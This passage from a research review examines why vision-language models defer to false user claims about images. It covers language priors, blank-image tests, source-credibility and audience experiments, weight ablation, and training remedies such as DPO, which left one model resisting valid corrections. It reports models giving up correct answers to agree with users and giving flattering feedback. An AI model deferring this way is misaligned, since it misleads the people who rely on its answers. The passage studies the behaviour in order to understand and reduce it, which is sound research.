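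Poor vision is unlikely to explain this. A simple classifier using only the output of image encoders got the leg count right 95% of the time. Telling the models to check their answers, or to rely only on the image, helped very little. Across the whole benchmark, which also includes altered logos, flags and game boards, the models averaged 17%, while people under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

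It is less certain that the expectation comes from text. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on the altered picture, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 percentage points, which suggests that words alone can strengthen the expectation. But they also drew grids in which every cell except one followed a pattern. No text describes these grids, yet the models answered as if the odd cell fitted the pattern 43% of the time. The models have also seen many photographs of four-legged pumas. Some of what researchers call a language prior may therefore be a visual one, and these results don't by themselves show that pretraining on text is the cause.

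Errors that a language prior causes on a neutral question are not visual sycophancy, and a flip rate excludes most of them. Suppose the image evidence adds 3 to the log-odds of the correct answer, and the user's false claim, which is also the typical answer, subtracts 2. If the prior subtracts 4, the log-odds are −1 on the neutral question, so the model is already wrong. If the prior subtracts 0.5, the log-odds are +2.5 before the claim and +0.5 after it, so the model keeps its correct answer. The claim flips the answer only if the prior subtracts between 1 and 3. Language priors therefore contribute to visual sycophancy when they weaken a correct answer enough for the user's claim to overturn it, but not enough to overturn it alone.

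### Priors and false claims in one benchmark

Separating a prior from deference to a claim requires an experiment that varies both. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *V-FAT*, built one from about 800 atypical images in two earlier collections. Their 4,026 questions fall into three levels:

- level 1 pairs an atypical image with a neutral question;
- level 2 pairs an ordinary image with a prompt that asserts something false about it;
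- level 3 pairs an atypical image with a prompt that asserts the typical but false answer.

With bananas, level 1 would pair a blue banana with a plain question about its colour. Level 2 would pair a yellow banana with a user who calls it blue, and level 3 a blue banana with a user who calls it yellow. Half the questions are multiple-choice and half ask for a short written answer, which a language model grades. Other models wrote the questions and misleading prompts.

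The table gives the accuracy of five of the 12 models:

| Model | Multiple choice, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Open-ended, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.48% | 83.11% | 77.15% | 68.54% | 78.48% | 65.56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.05% | 78.81% | 95.36% | 80.46% | 71.19% | 77.48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.23% | 59.60% | 54.97% | 62.25% | 64.57% | 49.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 80.46% | 85.43% | 82.45% | 73.51% | 55.96% | 63.25% |
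| Gemma 3 12B | 53.97% | 46.36% | 40.40% | 56.62% | 60.93% | 47.68% |

The earlier illustration helps to show what each comparison measures. Here the prior is a positive number, the strength with which the model expects the typical answer:

- log-odds at level 1 = image evidence − prior
- log-odds at level 2 = image evidence + prior − weight on the claim
- log-odds at level 3 = image evidence − prior − weight on the claim

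With image evidence of 3, a prior of 2 and a claim weight of 2, the log-odds are +1, +3 and −1, so the model answers correctly about 73%, 95% and 27% of the time, respectively.

Levels 1 and 3 both use atypical images, where the prior works against the truth, but only level 3 adds a false claim, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the claim's effect. In open-ended answers, all 12 models did worse at level 3, by 3 to 13 percentage points and by 9 on average. In multiple choice, the average loss was 4 points, and Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL 72B did slightly better with the false claim. Almost all the published accuracies equal a whole number divided by 302, so each is probably based on about 300 questions, and differences of a few points may be chance.

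These are net losses, so if both levels use the same questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at least 21% of its correct open-ended answers when the claim appeared, and GPT-5.1 lost at least 4%. The claim may add little at level 3 because it repeats an expectation the model has already learned. A model with a strong expectation that bananas are yellow will often have answered "yellow" at level 1, so the user has fewer correct answers to overturn.

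V-FAT has no neutral questions about ordinary images, so there is no way to tell how many level 2 questions a model would have answered correctly without the false claim. The level 2 score therefore can't be turned into a flip rate. The missing baseline also weakens the claim that level 3 tests whether priors and misleading prompts amplify each other. Amplification would mean that a false claim lowers accuracy more on atypical images than on ordinary ones, and the drop on ordinary images is unknown.

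Wang and colleagues describe the effect at level 2 as "alignment-induced" and attribute it to supervised tuning and RLHF. Their experiment can't support that label, because they tested no base model, and Yao and colleagues found that text-only base models already shifted towards claims in the prompt.

GPT-5.1 scored higher at level 2 than at level 1 in both formats. A possible explanation is that the images at level 2 are ordinary, so the prior supports the correct answer. By the formulas above, level 2 is easier than level 1 whenever twice the prior exceeds the weight on the claim. This is simpler than their interpretation, which takes the higher score as a sign that the model relies strongly on explicit instructions.

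The formulas also predict better results at level 2 than at level 3, since the two differ by twice the prior. That holds for 10 of the 12 models in multiple choice but only 5 in open-ended answers. Open-ended questions at level 2 ask the model to explain the scene under the false premise, which may make a correction look like a refusal to do the task. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 74% on level 2 in multiple choice and 40% in open-ended answers. Not all wrong open-ended answers defer to the false text. In the researchers' error analysis, 17% of open-ended answers matched it and 33% were wrong in some other way, although these totals don't agree with the accuracies in their main table.

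They therefore also report a Visual Robustness Score, which combines accuracy A with resistance R, the share of answers that avoid the false answer suggested by the text:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

A model that is right 60% of the time and gives the suggested false answer 30% of the time has a resistance of 70% and a score of about 0.65. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.79 between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Wang and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't remove the bias, but the accuracies suggest that it affects priors and claims differently. At level 1, the larger version gained 1 point in multiple choice and 6 in open-ended answers. At level 2, it gained 11 and 16 points. It was much better than the smaller version at rejecting false claims but only a little better at reporting unusual pictures. Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions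 of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the typical answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones.

### Answers about a blank image

A blank picture sets the image evidence to roughly zero, so any specific answer has to come from the wording of the question and the model's expectations. Hong and Quan used this to diagnose nine open models on 1,000 questions each. They replaced every picture with a black one of the same size and took three measures:

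- **Latent Anomaly Detection** is the gain in probability of sentences such as "The image is completely black" when the black image replaces the real one. They require the probability per token to rise about 4.5-fold before they say that the model has registered the change.
- **Visual Necessity Score** is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with the real image and with the black one, averaged over the 30% of positions where the two differ most.
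- **The response itself** shows whether the model commits to an answer or says that it cannot see anything. A language model makes this judgment.

Applied in that order, the measures sort each pairing of a model with a question into one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Black image registers | Next-token probabilities change | Response | Share of 9,000 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Blindness | No | not considered | not considered | 5.6% |
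| Language Shortcut | Yes | Little | not considered | 18.6% |
| Visual Sycophancy | Yes | Clearly | Commits to an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust Refusal | Yes | Clearly | Refuses or reports a blank image | 47.8% |

Language Shortcut is closest to a language prior as this article uses the term, since the model's predictions are nearly the same with and without the picture. But a black rectangle can't supply the answers in the Visual Sycophancy group either. The two groups differ in how much the real image would have mattered, and the boundary between them is partly arbitrary. When Hong and Quan raised the threshold for the Visual Necessity Score from 0.5 to 2.0, the share of Visual Sycophancy fell from 35.8% to 14.7%.

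These tests involve no user pressure, so the 28.1% doesn't measure deference to users, and Hong and Quan don't interpret it as approval-seeking. They consider "visual akrasia" (acting against one's own better evidence) an equally good name. A committed answer can also be reasonable, since some of the questions can be answered from background knowledge alone.

Earlier versions of the paper gave a much higher figure for Visual Sycophancy, 69.6% in the first version's abstract. The old rule counted a model's response as sycophantic if it was more probable than a stock refusal sentence, and it gives 75.9% for the nine models in the current version. A model's most likely response is nearly always more probable than a fixed sentence, even when the response is itself a refusal. Of the 6,828 pairings that reached this comparison, the rule labelled 6,827 as sycophantic, including 4,299 in which the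 model had refused.

The error was clear in the results for Qwen3-VL 32B, which invented an answer for 1.1% of the black images, although the old rule labelled 98.9% of its pairings as Visual Sycophancy. Hong and Quan now determine the outcome from the response, and they have withdrawn the claims that Visual Sycophancy dominates and that models no longer refuse. They had also reported that more accurate models had more Visual Sycophancy (a rank correlation of +0.60), but the corrected correlation is −0.65.

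The corrected results show a large change between two generations of Qwen models:

| Model | Visual Sycophancy | Robust Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 40.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.9% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.9% | 98.0% |

Hong and Quan hypothesise that post-training, the stages after pretraining, caused the change, but their data can't separate its effect from other differences between the generations. Their own attempts to reduce the behaviour in Qwen2.5-VL with DPO failed. However, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that further training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, did reduce open models' reliance on the question's text. If the hypothesis is right, post-training can weaken the influence of priors, even though the training explanation is that post-training causes deference.

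A model that refuses to describe a blank picture can still accept a false claim about a real one. Qwen3-VL 8B refused almost twice as often as Qwen2.5-VL 7B on black images, but the difference was much smaller on V-FAT's open-ended level 2 questions, where their accuracy was 48% and 40%. Some of those errors may not be deference, but the newer model still had trouble with false premises.

### Information that a model has but does not use

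A model that gives the typical answer may never have received the unusual detail, or it may have received it and let the prior win. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested this on the altered animals from *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, with three small open models that scored near zero on them. Their method was to redraw each picture from what the model still held of it:

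1. They put the picture through the model and kept only the image tokens from its last layer.
2. They trained a connector and an image generator to redraw pictures from such tokens, using only ordinary photographs.
3. They gave this system the tokens from altered animals.
4. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures.

The redrawn animals had the altered number of legs in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. A generator trained on ordinary photographs would not be expected to draw a fifth leg unless the tokens specified one, so information about such coarse features is evidently preserved all the way through the language model. This doesn't show that the model could have used it, because redrawing five legs is a different task from counting them, and the information still has to reach the later position in the text where the model writes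 its answer.

The researchers then used WhatIfVis, their benchmark of 3,049 altered examples, to test whether instructions could control which source the models used. The model receives each question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. It gets credit only if it gives the pictured answer under the first instruction and the usual answer under the second. Before further training, the models did this unreliably and failed in both directions. A model might say a five-legged horse has four legs when told to use the picture, and then call a watermelon's rind red, as pictured, when told to ignore it. Constant distrust of images can't explain the second error.

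Supervised training on the benchmark improved this control and carried over to other types of question. In the trained models, the researchers found a direction in the activations that governs the choice between the image and prior knowledge. They then set the activation along that direction to a fixed value:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c × u

Here h is the activation at the last token, u is the direction (a vector of length 1), and c is a constant with one value for following the image and another for following the prior. The same adjustment improved control in the original models, even without an instruction. Based on these results, much of the problem for the features tested is how the models weigh the image, not whether they perceive it. The models followed instructions to use or ignore information much more reliably when it came from a written sentence instead of the altered picture, and the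 difference grew with model size. No user disputed the picture in these tests, so they don't measure how the same setting would affect visual sycophancy.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, come closer to showing that models can use the information. They reasoned that if a few solved examples in the prompt correct an error, the model must already have the visual skill. Their five tasks cover leg counts, animal colours, traffic sign shapes, and the direction and position of objects. The main set has 650 ordinary images and 510 altered ones. The examples in the prompt mix both kinds and balance the answer options where possible.

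With 16 examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose by 27.2 percentage points on altered images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. This difference suggests that the examples taught more than the answer format, which should have helped about equally on both kinds of image. Models of roughly 30 billion parameters from five families improved by 9.7 to 30.3 points on both kinds of image combined. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the altered images. Examples also helped little when the underlying visual skill was weak.

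The examples may work by lowering the prior. Many of them contradict the usual expectation, which is evidence that unusual pictures are common in this prompt. If the image evidence is 3 and the examples reduce the prior from 2 to 0.5, the log-odds of the true answer rise from +1 to +2.5, although the picture is no clearer. Results on leg counting fit this reading. The 32B model gained 32.6 points on altered animals and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones, where the expectation had been helping it. Lowering the prior this way would itself be a form of in-context updating, based on information from the examples.

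Putting examples in the prompt doesn't reliably help. Vo and colleagues also tried examples of altered animals and found no benefit, and some reasoning models generated doubts about whether the examples were valid. The two research groups tested different models, and their examples may have differed in number and balance. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), crops, enlargements and outlines of the relevant area helped in some settings, but models often still gave the typical answer even when these views showed the unusual detail clearly.

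Priors also matter less for some questions, where the image itself can mislead a model. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) covers yes/no questions about attributes, such as colour and material, that the pictured object did not have. The model's response to the real image explained its false "yes" answers better than the answer it leaned towards without an image. For individual words, the prior predicted mistakes about colours but not materials.

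### When the false claim is the unusual one

The earlier banana arithmetic showed that a language prior makes deference more likely only if the user's false claim is more typical than the truth. Most photographs show ordinary things, so a false claim about one is usually less typical than the truth. Priors should therefore reduce visual sycophancy on ordinary pictures, on average. Models can still fail when the prior favors the truth, as on V-FAT's second level, where the 12 models answered between 15% and 54% of the multiple-choice questions wrong. V-FAT has no neutral version, so the models might have made some of these errors anyway. But Vo and colleagues' five models made no mistakes on unaltered pictures, which suggests that the false claim caused many of the errors.

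The same reasoning applies to MM-SY, where there is no reason for the user's wrong option to be the typical one. LLaVA-1.5 still gave up nearly all its correct answers, a rate too high to be explained by expectations about what is usual. The model must have given the user's claim a large weight, had weak evidence from the image, or both.

A cleaner test would show the model a picture of a blue banana and have the user claim that it is yellow in one conversation and red in another. The image and the user's insistence would be the same in both. If the model accepted "yellow" more often than "red", the difference would come from the language prior, and its acceptance of "red" would need another explanation. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

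## Deference to the user or to any text in the prompt

If a model agrees with a user that a blue banana is red, neither the picture nor an expectation about bananas can explain the answer, because only the user's claim points to red. The third explanation, in-context updating, covers this case because the claim is new text in the prompt rather than a stored expectation. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend this view with experiments on text questions. They consider updating generally useful, since a model that ignored its prompt could not accept a correction or use a retrieved document. On their account, deference occurs when the model gives an unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves.

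A model that seeks approval should defer more to the user's claims than to those of other sources, and should defer less when the user will never see the answer, whereas a model that treats claims as evidence should defer equally whether or not the user will see it.

How much weight a claim deserves depends on the source's record. Suppose a question has ten options, and a source is right a fraction p of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong options. When the source names an option, the log-odds of that option over any other should rise by

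warranted weight = ln( p / ((1 − p) / 9) )

This is about 0.8 for a source that is right 20% of the time, 2.2 at 50% and 4.4 at 90%. A model that favours its own answer over the named one by 3 should keep its answer with the first two sources and switch with the third, even when the third is wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad likewise judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. They don't assume models follow such a rule.

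### The same false claim from different speakers

The researchers used MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of academic multiple-choice questions, to test two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) as well as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, which another model had picked as the most plausible mistake. The sentence came from one of several sources:

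- the user, who believes that the option is right;
- a neutral third party, such as a friend whom the user asked;
- an expert, such as a professor of the subject;
- a reference work, such as a textbook;
- several independent sources that agree;
- a lookup tool that the model itself calls.

All of these sources changed the models' answers. Credible sources did so far more often than the user, and the tool's result was among the most influential. Models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). A user who merely reported the tool's answer changed most models' answers nearly as often as the tool did. The apparent quality of the evidence therefore seems to matter more than the channel it comes through.

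The researchers also tested prompts in which the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong options. They swapped the options and the order of the two statements to cancel out the effects of both. When a model changed its answer, it usually chose the option endorsed by the more credible source, often by a large margin.

These results are hard to explain if the main cause is a wish to please the user. But the user's claim swayed the models more often than the neutral third party's, though both were equally unsupported. This could be a social effect specific to users. It could also reflect the wording, since "I believe the answer is B" is a direct assertion and "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was B" is hearsay.

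*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) puts more emphasis on the difference between deferring to sources and agreeing with users. It compares an endorsement from a verified outside source with a user's own claim to expertise, keeping the endorsed answer fixed, and concludes that the two behaviors are not interchangeable.

All four models in the source test had already been trained as assistants, so the test can't show when they learned to weigh sources. Yao and colleagues found a similar ranking of speakers in text-only base models, which suggests that some of this ranking comes from pretraining. However, the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested rarely followed a user's suggestion in a chat format.

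### Who will see the answer

A model could also give the user one answer and a neutral examiner another. To test this, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness.

The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount whether the models were told that the user or only a grader would read them. The models might have ignored the instructions about the audience, so the researchers ran two checks. They asked the models who would receive the answer, and they added a side task with two choices. RELAY earned points only if the user received the response, and SAFE earned a fixed number regardless. If RELAY was worth 0.8 and SAFE 0.4, for instance, RELAY was better when the user was reading and SAFE was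 better when only the grader was. The checks indicated that the models understood who the audience was and used that information when it affected the score.

The result is evidence against strategic sycophancy, in which a model agrees because it infers that the user will see its answer. The model could still have learned a habit of agreeing from ratings. The mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which Shapira also co-wrote, does not require the model to anticipate approval. If people read and rated the responses throughout training, the reward did not teach the model to answer differently when the user would not see the answer. The user's sentence is still in the prompt when only a grader will read the answer, so it can trigger the same habit.

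Telling the models that only correctness counted may also have reduced approval-seeking in both conditions, which would make a difference between them harder to find. Comprehension checks show that a model can state the rules, but not that it acts as if they were true. The test also didn't include any model as it was before preference training, so it can't show whether that training increased the deference that remained in private.

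### Deference and useful updating fall together

If one process produces both deference and useful updating, models that resist users should also resist good evidence. A test of this prediction used a set of questions, half of which the model had first answered correctly and half wrongly. The prompt suggested a wrong option for the first half and the right option for the second. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a trustworthy source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic if judged only by its response to users, but it also rejected many valid corrections.

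Some of this pattern may come from how confident each model was in its first answer, since a more confident model would resist both the user and other sources. Comparing the same model before and after a change avoids much of this problem. System prompts that warned against agreeing with the user also lowered adoption of the source's answer, although they did not mention other sources. The reductions in agreement with the user and with the source were correlated across these prompts and, for open models, changes to the activations. The correlation was 0.87 in the four commercial models and 0.90 in two open ones.

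The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside the two open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They removed weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, in four steps:

1. They collected 512 examples for each model in which a user's unsupported suggestion or doubt had made it abandon a correct answer.
2. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the probability of the deferring response. The estimate is the average of −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is the negative logarithm of that probability.
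3. They made the same kind of estimate on 512 neutral questions and ordinary requests, and protected the weights that mattered most there.
4. They set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest scores, about one in ten million of those eligible.

On new questions with the same kinds of user prompt, the share of answers that flipped fell from 57.4% to 37.5% for Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% for Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. The share also fell with unfamiliar wordings and on a dataset that the researchers had not used to choose the weights. No score on a dozen general tests of knowledge, reading and coding fell by more than 4 points.

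No outside source appeared in the examples that the researchers used to choose the weights, yet the models also became less responsive to such sources. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds towards the answer it named, before and after the removal:

| Model and situation | Claim from the user, before and after | Claim from a reliable source, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, first answer wrong, claim correct | 5.91 and 2.95 | 6.14 and 2.86 |
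| Llama, first answer right, claim false | 5.59 and 3.63 | 6.49 and 3.88 |
| Qwen, first answer wrong, claim correct | 19.06 and 13.29 | 24.86 and 18.72 |
| Qwen, first answer right, claim false | 16.37 and 9.42 | 24.97 and 15.91 |

In every row, the effects of the source's claim and the user's claim shrank by similar proportions, within roughly 6 percentage points of each other. Llama lost more of its response to correct claims (50% to 53%) than to false ones (35% to 40%). The intervention therefore reduced Llama's useful updating more than its deference.

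In a second test, the researchers chose 1,000 weights again, using only claims from reliable sources. The new set shared 38.8% of its weights with the original set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. As a practical ceiling, repeating the original selection with different examples of user pressure gave an overlap of 84.7% for Llama and 69.9% for Qwen. A control set, chosen for recalling facts, shared only about 1%. The overlap between user and source claims is far above the control but a little under half the ceiling, so some of the weights may be specific to users.

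It is less certain what the shared part does. It might weigh evidence, or it might just make the model more likely to choose an option the prompt names. The published prompts endorse an option or cast doubt on it, but none mentions one neutrally, a control that Yao and colleagues did include. The removal also weakened the effect of doubts, which push a model away from the named option, so a tendency to repeat that option is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the effect of doubts shrank by only 11% to 17% in Llama, compared with 34% to 41% in Qwen. After the removal, the models could still learn new labels from examples in the prompt, so it probably did not damage their use of context in general.

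We also can't tell from the overlap where the mechanism came from, because both models had already been instruction-tuned. If pretraining created a general tendency to follow claims and later training strengthened it, the same weights would support both behaviours. Chen and colleagues' comparison of attention heads before and after tuning is consistent with this explanation.

The result also doesn't extend to every kind of sycophancy. After the removal, Llama's rate of overly positive feedback on users' work was almost unchanged (49.4% before, 49.9% after), and Qwen's rose from 42.2% to 47.9%. Approval may matter more for flattery than for factual claims.

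### False text beside an image

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models follow false text that is not presented as a user's belief. They gave ten models questions about everyday photographs, documents, mathematical figures and websites. For all but the website questions, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and a similar one that supported a wrong answer. The prompt included a warning that the text might contain errors.

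Their text preference ratio covers questions on which a model gives different answers from the image alone and from the text alone. It is the share of responses that match the text's answer, out of those that match either one. The table shows results with false descriptions of everyday photographs:

| Model | Accuracy, image alone | Accuracy with a false description | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
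| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |

Several models lost a large share of their correct answers even though no user had vouched for the text. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 35 points, but its preference ratio stayed fairly low because the ratio leaves out responses that match neither source. The models also followed the text more when it seemed more relevant to the question. Asking them to focus on the image helped little. Qwen2-VL's average ratio was 16.8% when it was told to focus on the text and 14.2% when it was told to focus on the image.

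This partly supports the updating explanation for images. Deng and colleagues did not also present the same false content as a user's claim, so their results can't show whether a claim from the user would have had more influence than a description. A tuned model may also treat any text in the prompt as something the user wants it to use, in which case training to follow users could increase deference to descriptions too.

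Their account of the cause is close to Pi and colleagues' training imbalance. Suppose a developer trains on N text-only examples and M examples with images. Under certain assumptions, Deng and colleagues derive an upper bound on the expected error for each kind of data. The bound for image data includes the term

N / (N + M) × cross-modal error

while the bound for text data has M / (N + M) in the same place. The cross-modal error is a fixed quantity that depends on how the two kinds of data differ. If 99% of the examples are text, the multiplier is 0.99 for images and 0.01 for text, so the guarantee is much weaker for images. Deng and colleagues say that this imbalance "may" make models favour text.

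The argument is weakest in moving from the bound to the behaviour, because a looser limit on errors with images does not by itself make a model choose text when the two conflict. The derivation also treats all the data as one pool, whereas developers usually train on text first and add images later. All the models in the table build on extensive text training, yet their preference ratios range from under 10% to over 85%, so other parts of training must account for much of the variation.

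Deng and colleagues also found that training can make a model defer less to false text while keeping some of the benefit of true text. They trained two models on 1,000 examples that mixed true, false and irrelevant descriptions with ordinary questions. Before training, a false description lowered LLaVA-NeXT 7B's accuracy by 51 points compared with the image alone, and a true one raised it by 13. After training, the loss was 6 points and the gain was 10. Qwen2-VL 7B came closer to ignoring text altogether, with its loss falling from 35 points to 1 and its gain from 7 points to 3.

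### Patients, physicians and answer keys

Medical questions offer a natural way to vary the speaker. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *EchoBench*, asked 24 models to diagnose 2,122 medical images while the user, speaking as a patient, a physician or a medical student, suggested a wrong diagnosis. Each role had three kinds of claim, with ten prompts for each kind. The table gives the share of answers that matched the wrong suggestion, calculated as the average of the published rates for all 24 models:

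| User's role | Basis of the claim and rate | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | websites 76.2%; a well-known hospital 74.7%; a friend or relative 68.1% | 73.0% |
| Physician | own experience 75.3%; recent cases 73.6%; colleagues' agreement 72.5% | 73.8% |
| Medical student | a senior physician 75.2%; a textbook 73.9%; a remembered case 71.5% | 73.5% |

The user's role changed the result by less than a point on average, but the basis of the claim changed it by up to 8 points within a role. Similarly, in the text results, the apparent support for a claim mattered more than whether the user made it. The pattern was clearer in some newer models. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong diagnosis 50.3% of the time when a physician cited long personal experience, and 67.1% of the time when a student cited a senior physician.

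*EchoBench* does not isolate the effect of who makes a claim. The user delivers every claim to the model, the wording changes with the speaker's role, and the researchers kept only prompts that had produced deference in preliminary trials. That selection may have reduced the differences between speakers by discarding the weaker prompts.

Yuan and colleagues also count every answer that matches the wrong suggestion, including answers that the model would have given anyway, so their rates are not flip rates. GPT-4.1 matched the suggestion on 59.2% of questions but got 33.7% wrong without one, so its flip rate could be anywhere between about 38% and 89%. Medical departments with lower accuracy had higher rates, but this way of counting would produce some of that pattern even if accuracy had no effect on deference.

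A later study, *GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026), keeps the claim fixed and changes only its label. Dessai made pictures of worksheets with questions about everyday trade-offs, each with two defensible answers. After finding which answer a model consistently preferred, he put that answer in the student's field and the opposite one on a card below it. The card's heading either read "Alternative answer" or attributed the answer to a peer review, a teacher review or the official answer key. In the prompt, he told the models to ignore all such annotations.

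On the 45 questions for which Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 all had a stable preference, the models chose the card's answer 5.4% of the time under the plain heading. The rate was 7.2% when the heading named a peer, 12.3% when it named a teacher and 24.9% when it named the official key. The increase for the peer is compatible with no effect, but the increases for the teacher (6.9 points) and the key (19.5 points) are not. Position and wording can't explain these increases, because only the heading changed.

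The ranking fits models updating on how reliable a source seems. But an answer key also tells a model which answer a grader will mark as correct, so a model trained to please whoever scores it would follow the key too, and this design can't separate the two explanations. The questions also have no single right answer, and the pictures contain only text, so Dessai did not test whether a model would abandon something it had seen correctly. The ranking may differ for claims about what a picture shows, since in Islam and colleagues' visual test a bare statement of the wrong answer moved models more than an appeal to authority did.

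### One claim, varied by speaker, audience and training stage

A limited literature search found no experiment that tests base and tuned versions of the same model on one false claim about an image while varying who makes the claim and who reads the answer. Such an experiment could use a photograph of a boy in a blue shirt, which every version describes correctly when asked neutrally, and the claim that the shirt is red. The claim would come from the user, another person the user quotes, a caption or a tool. Another prompt would mention red without mentioning the shirt, to measure simple repetition. In one condition the user would read the answer, and in the other only a grader would.

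Using Yao and colleagues' "push", the amount by which a claim lowers the log-odds of the model's answer, the main comparisons would be

user premium = push from the user − push from an equally unsupported third party

audience effect = push when the user will read the answer − push when only a grader will

Suppose that before preference training, the user's claim has a push of 1.5 and the third party's has 1.4. If training raises these to 3.0 and 1.6, the user premium grows from 0.1 to 1.4, and most of what training added is specific to users. If it raises them to 3.0 and 2.9, training has made the model follow claims in general. If they were already 3.0 and 2.9 before preference training, ratings are not needed to explain the deference. A large user premium with no audience effect would point to a learned habit of trusting users rather than a calculation about approval.

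As in the text-only studies, a base model would need the exchange as plain text, and the audience condition might not work as intended on it. The prompt should also state that the user has only seen the same photograph. Someone who took the picture may know the shirt's colour better than the model can infer it from the image, so deferring to that person could be reasonable.

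## Interventions on each suspected cause

Until someone runs such an experiment, attempts to remove deference offer the most direct evidence about its causes in vision-language models. If researchers remove a suspected cause and the model defers less, that cause was probably contributing. But a remedy can compensate for a cause it leaves in place. For example, preference training almost eliminated deference in LLaVA-1.5, which had never had preference training before, so the remedy can't have worked by undoing earlier preference training.

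A remedy's side effects give a better idea of what it changed. In the earlier illustration, giving claims less weight lowers both the flip rate and the correction rate and leaves neutral answers alone. Strengthening the image evidence should also make neutral answers more accurate. When the conversation already contains the model's first answer, training can have a further effect, which is to make the model repeat itself:

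log-odds of the first answer over the user's = support for the first answer + pull towards repeating it − weight on the claim

Suppose the model has support of 2 for a right first answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the user's contrary claim has a weight of 3. Without any pull towards repeating its first answer, the log-odds of the model keeping it are −1 for the right answer and −2 for the wrong one, so it gives up both. A pull of 3 raises the log-odds to +2 and +1, so it keeps both. The model then resists false claims without using the picture, but it also resists corrections.

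One number helps to tell these cases apart:

selectivity = correction rate − flip rate

Selectivity is zero if the model accepts the user's answer equally often whether that answer is right or wrong. A positive value doesn't prove that the model used the picture again, since it may be less confident in its wrong answers.

### Training models to resist the user

On MM-SY, Li and colleagues tried three remedies on LLaVA-1.5 and measured its response to both false claims and valid corrections:

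- They added a system prompt telling the model to be confident and to stand up for what is right.
- They repeated its supervised tuning with 1,000 new examples among about 665,000. In some of these the model rejects a false claim, and in others it accepts a valid correction.
- They applied DPO to 10,000 synthetic examples of the same two kinds, always preferring the true answer.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Accuracy on the first question | Flip rate | Correction rate | Selectivity (points) |
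|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 4.0 |
| System prompt | 84.7% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 1.4 |
| Supervised tuning | 88.1% | 25.4% | 42.1% | 16.7 |
| DPO | 84.3% | 5.4% | 1.7% | −3.7 |

After DPO, the model accepted wrong answers from the user slightly more often than right ones. It had apparently learned to keep its first answer, which is surprising because accepting corrections made up half of the training objective. Li and colleagues searched widely for better DPO settings, but the model resisted correction each time.

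A possible reason is that the two kinds of example look almost identical as text. In both, the model gives an answer and the user proposes another. Only the picture shows which answer is right, so a model that makes little use of the picture has to respond the same way to both. Repeating the first answer is the better choice if most first answers in the training examples are right. Most of LLaVA-1.5's first answers on the benchmark are right, but Li and colleagues don't state the proportion in their training data, so this explanation remains a guess.

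Overall accuracy would hide the problem, because a model can score well by never changing its answer. If the user contradicts every first answer, with a false claim when the model is right and the truth when it is wrong, the published rates imply a final accuracy of about 20% for the original model, 71% for the supervised version and 80% for the DPO version. A model that always repeated its first answer would reach 84%.

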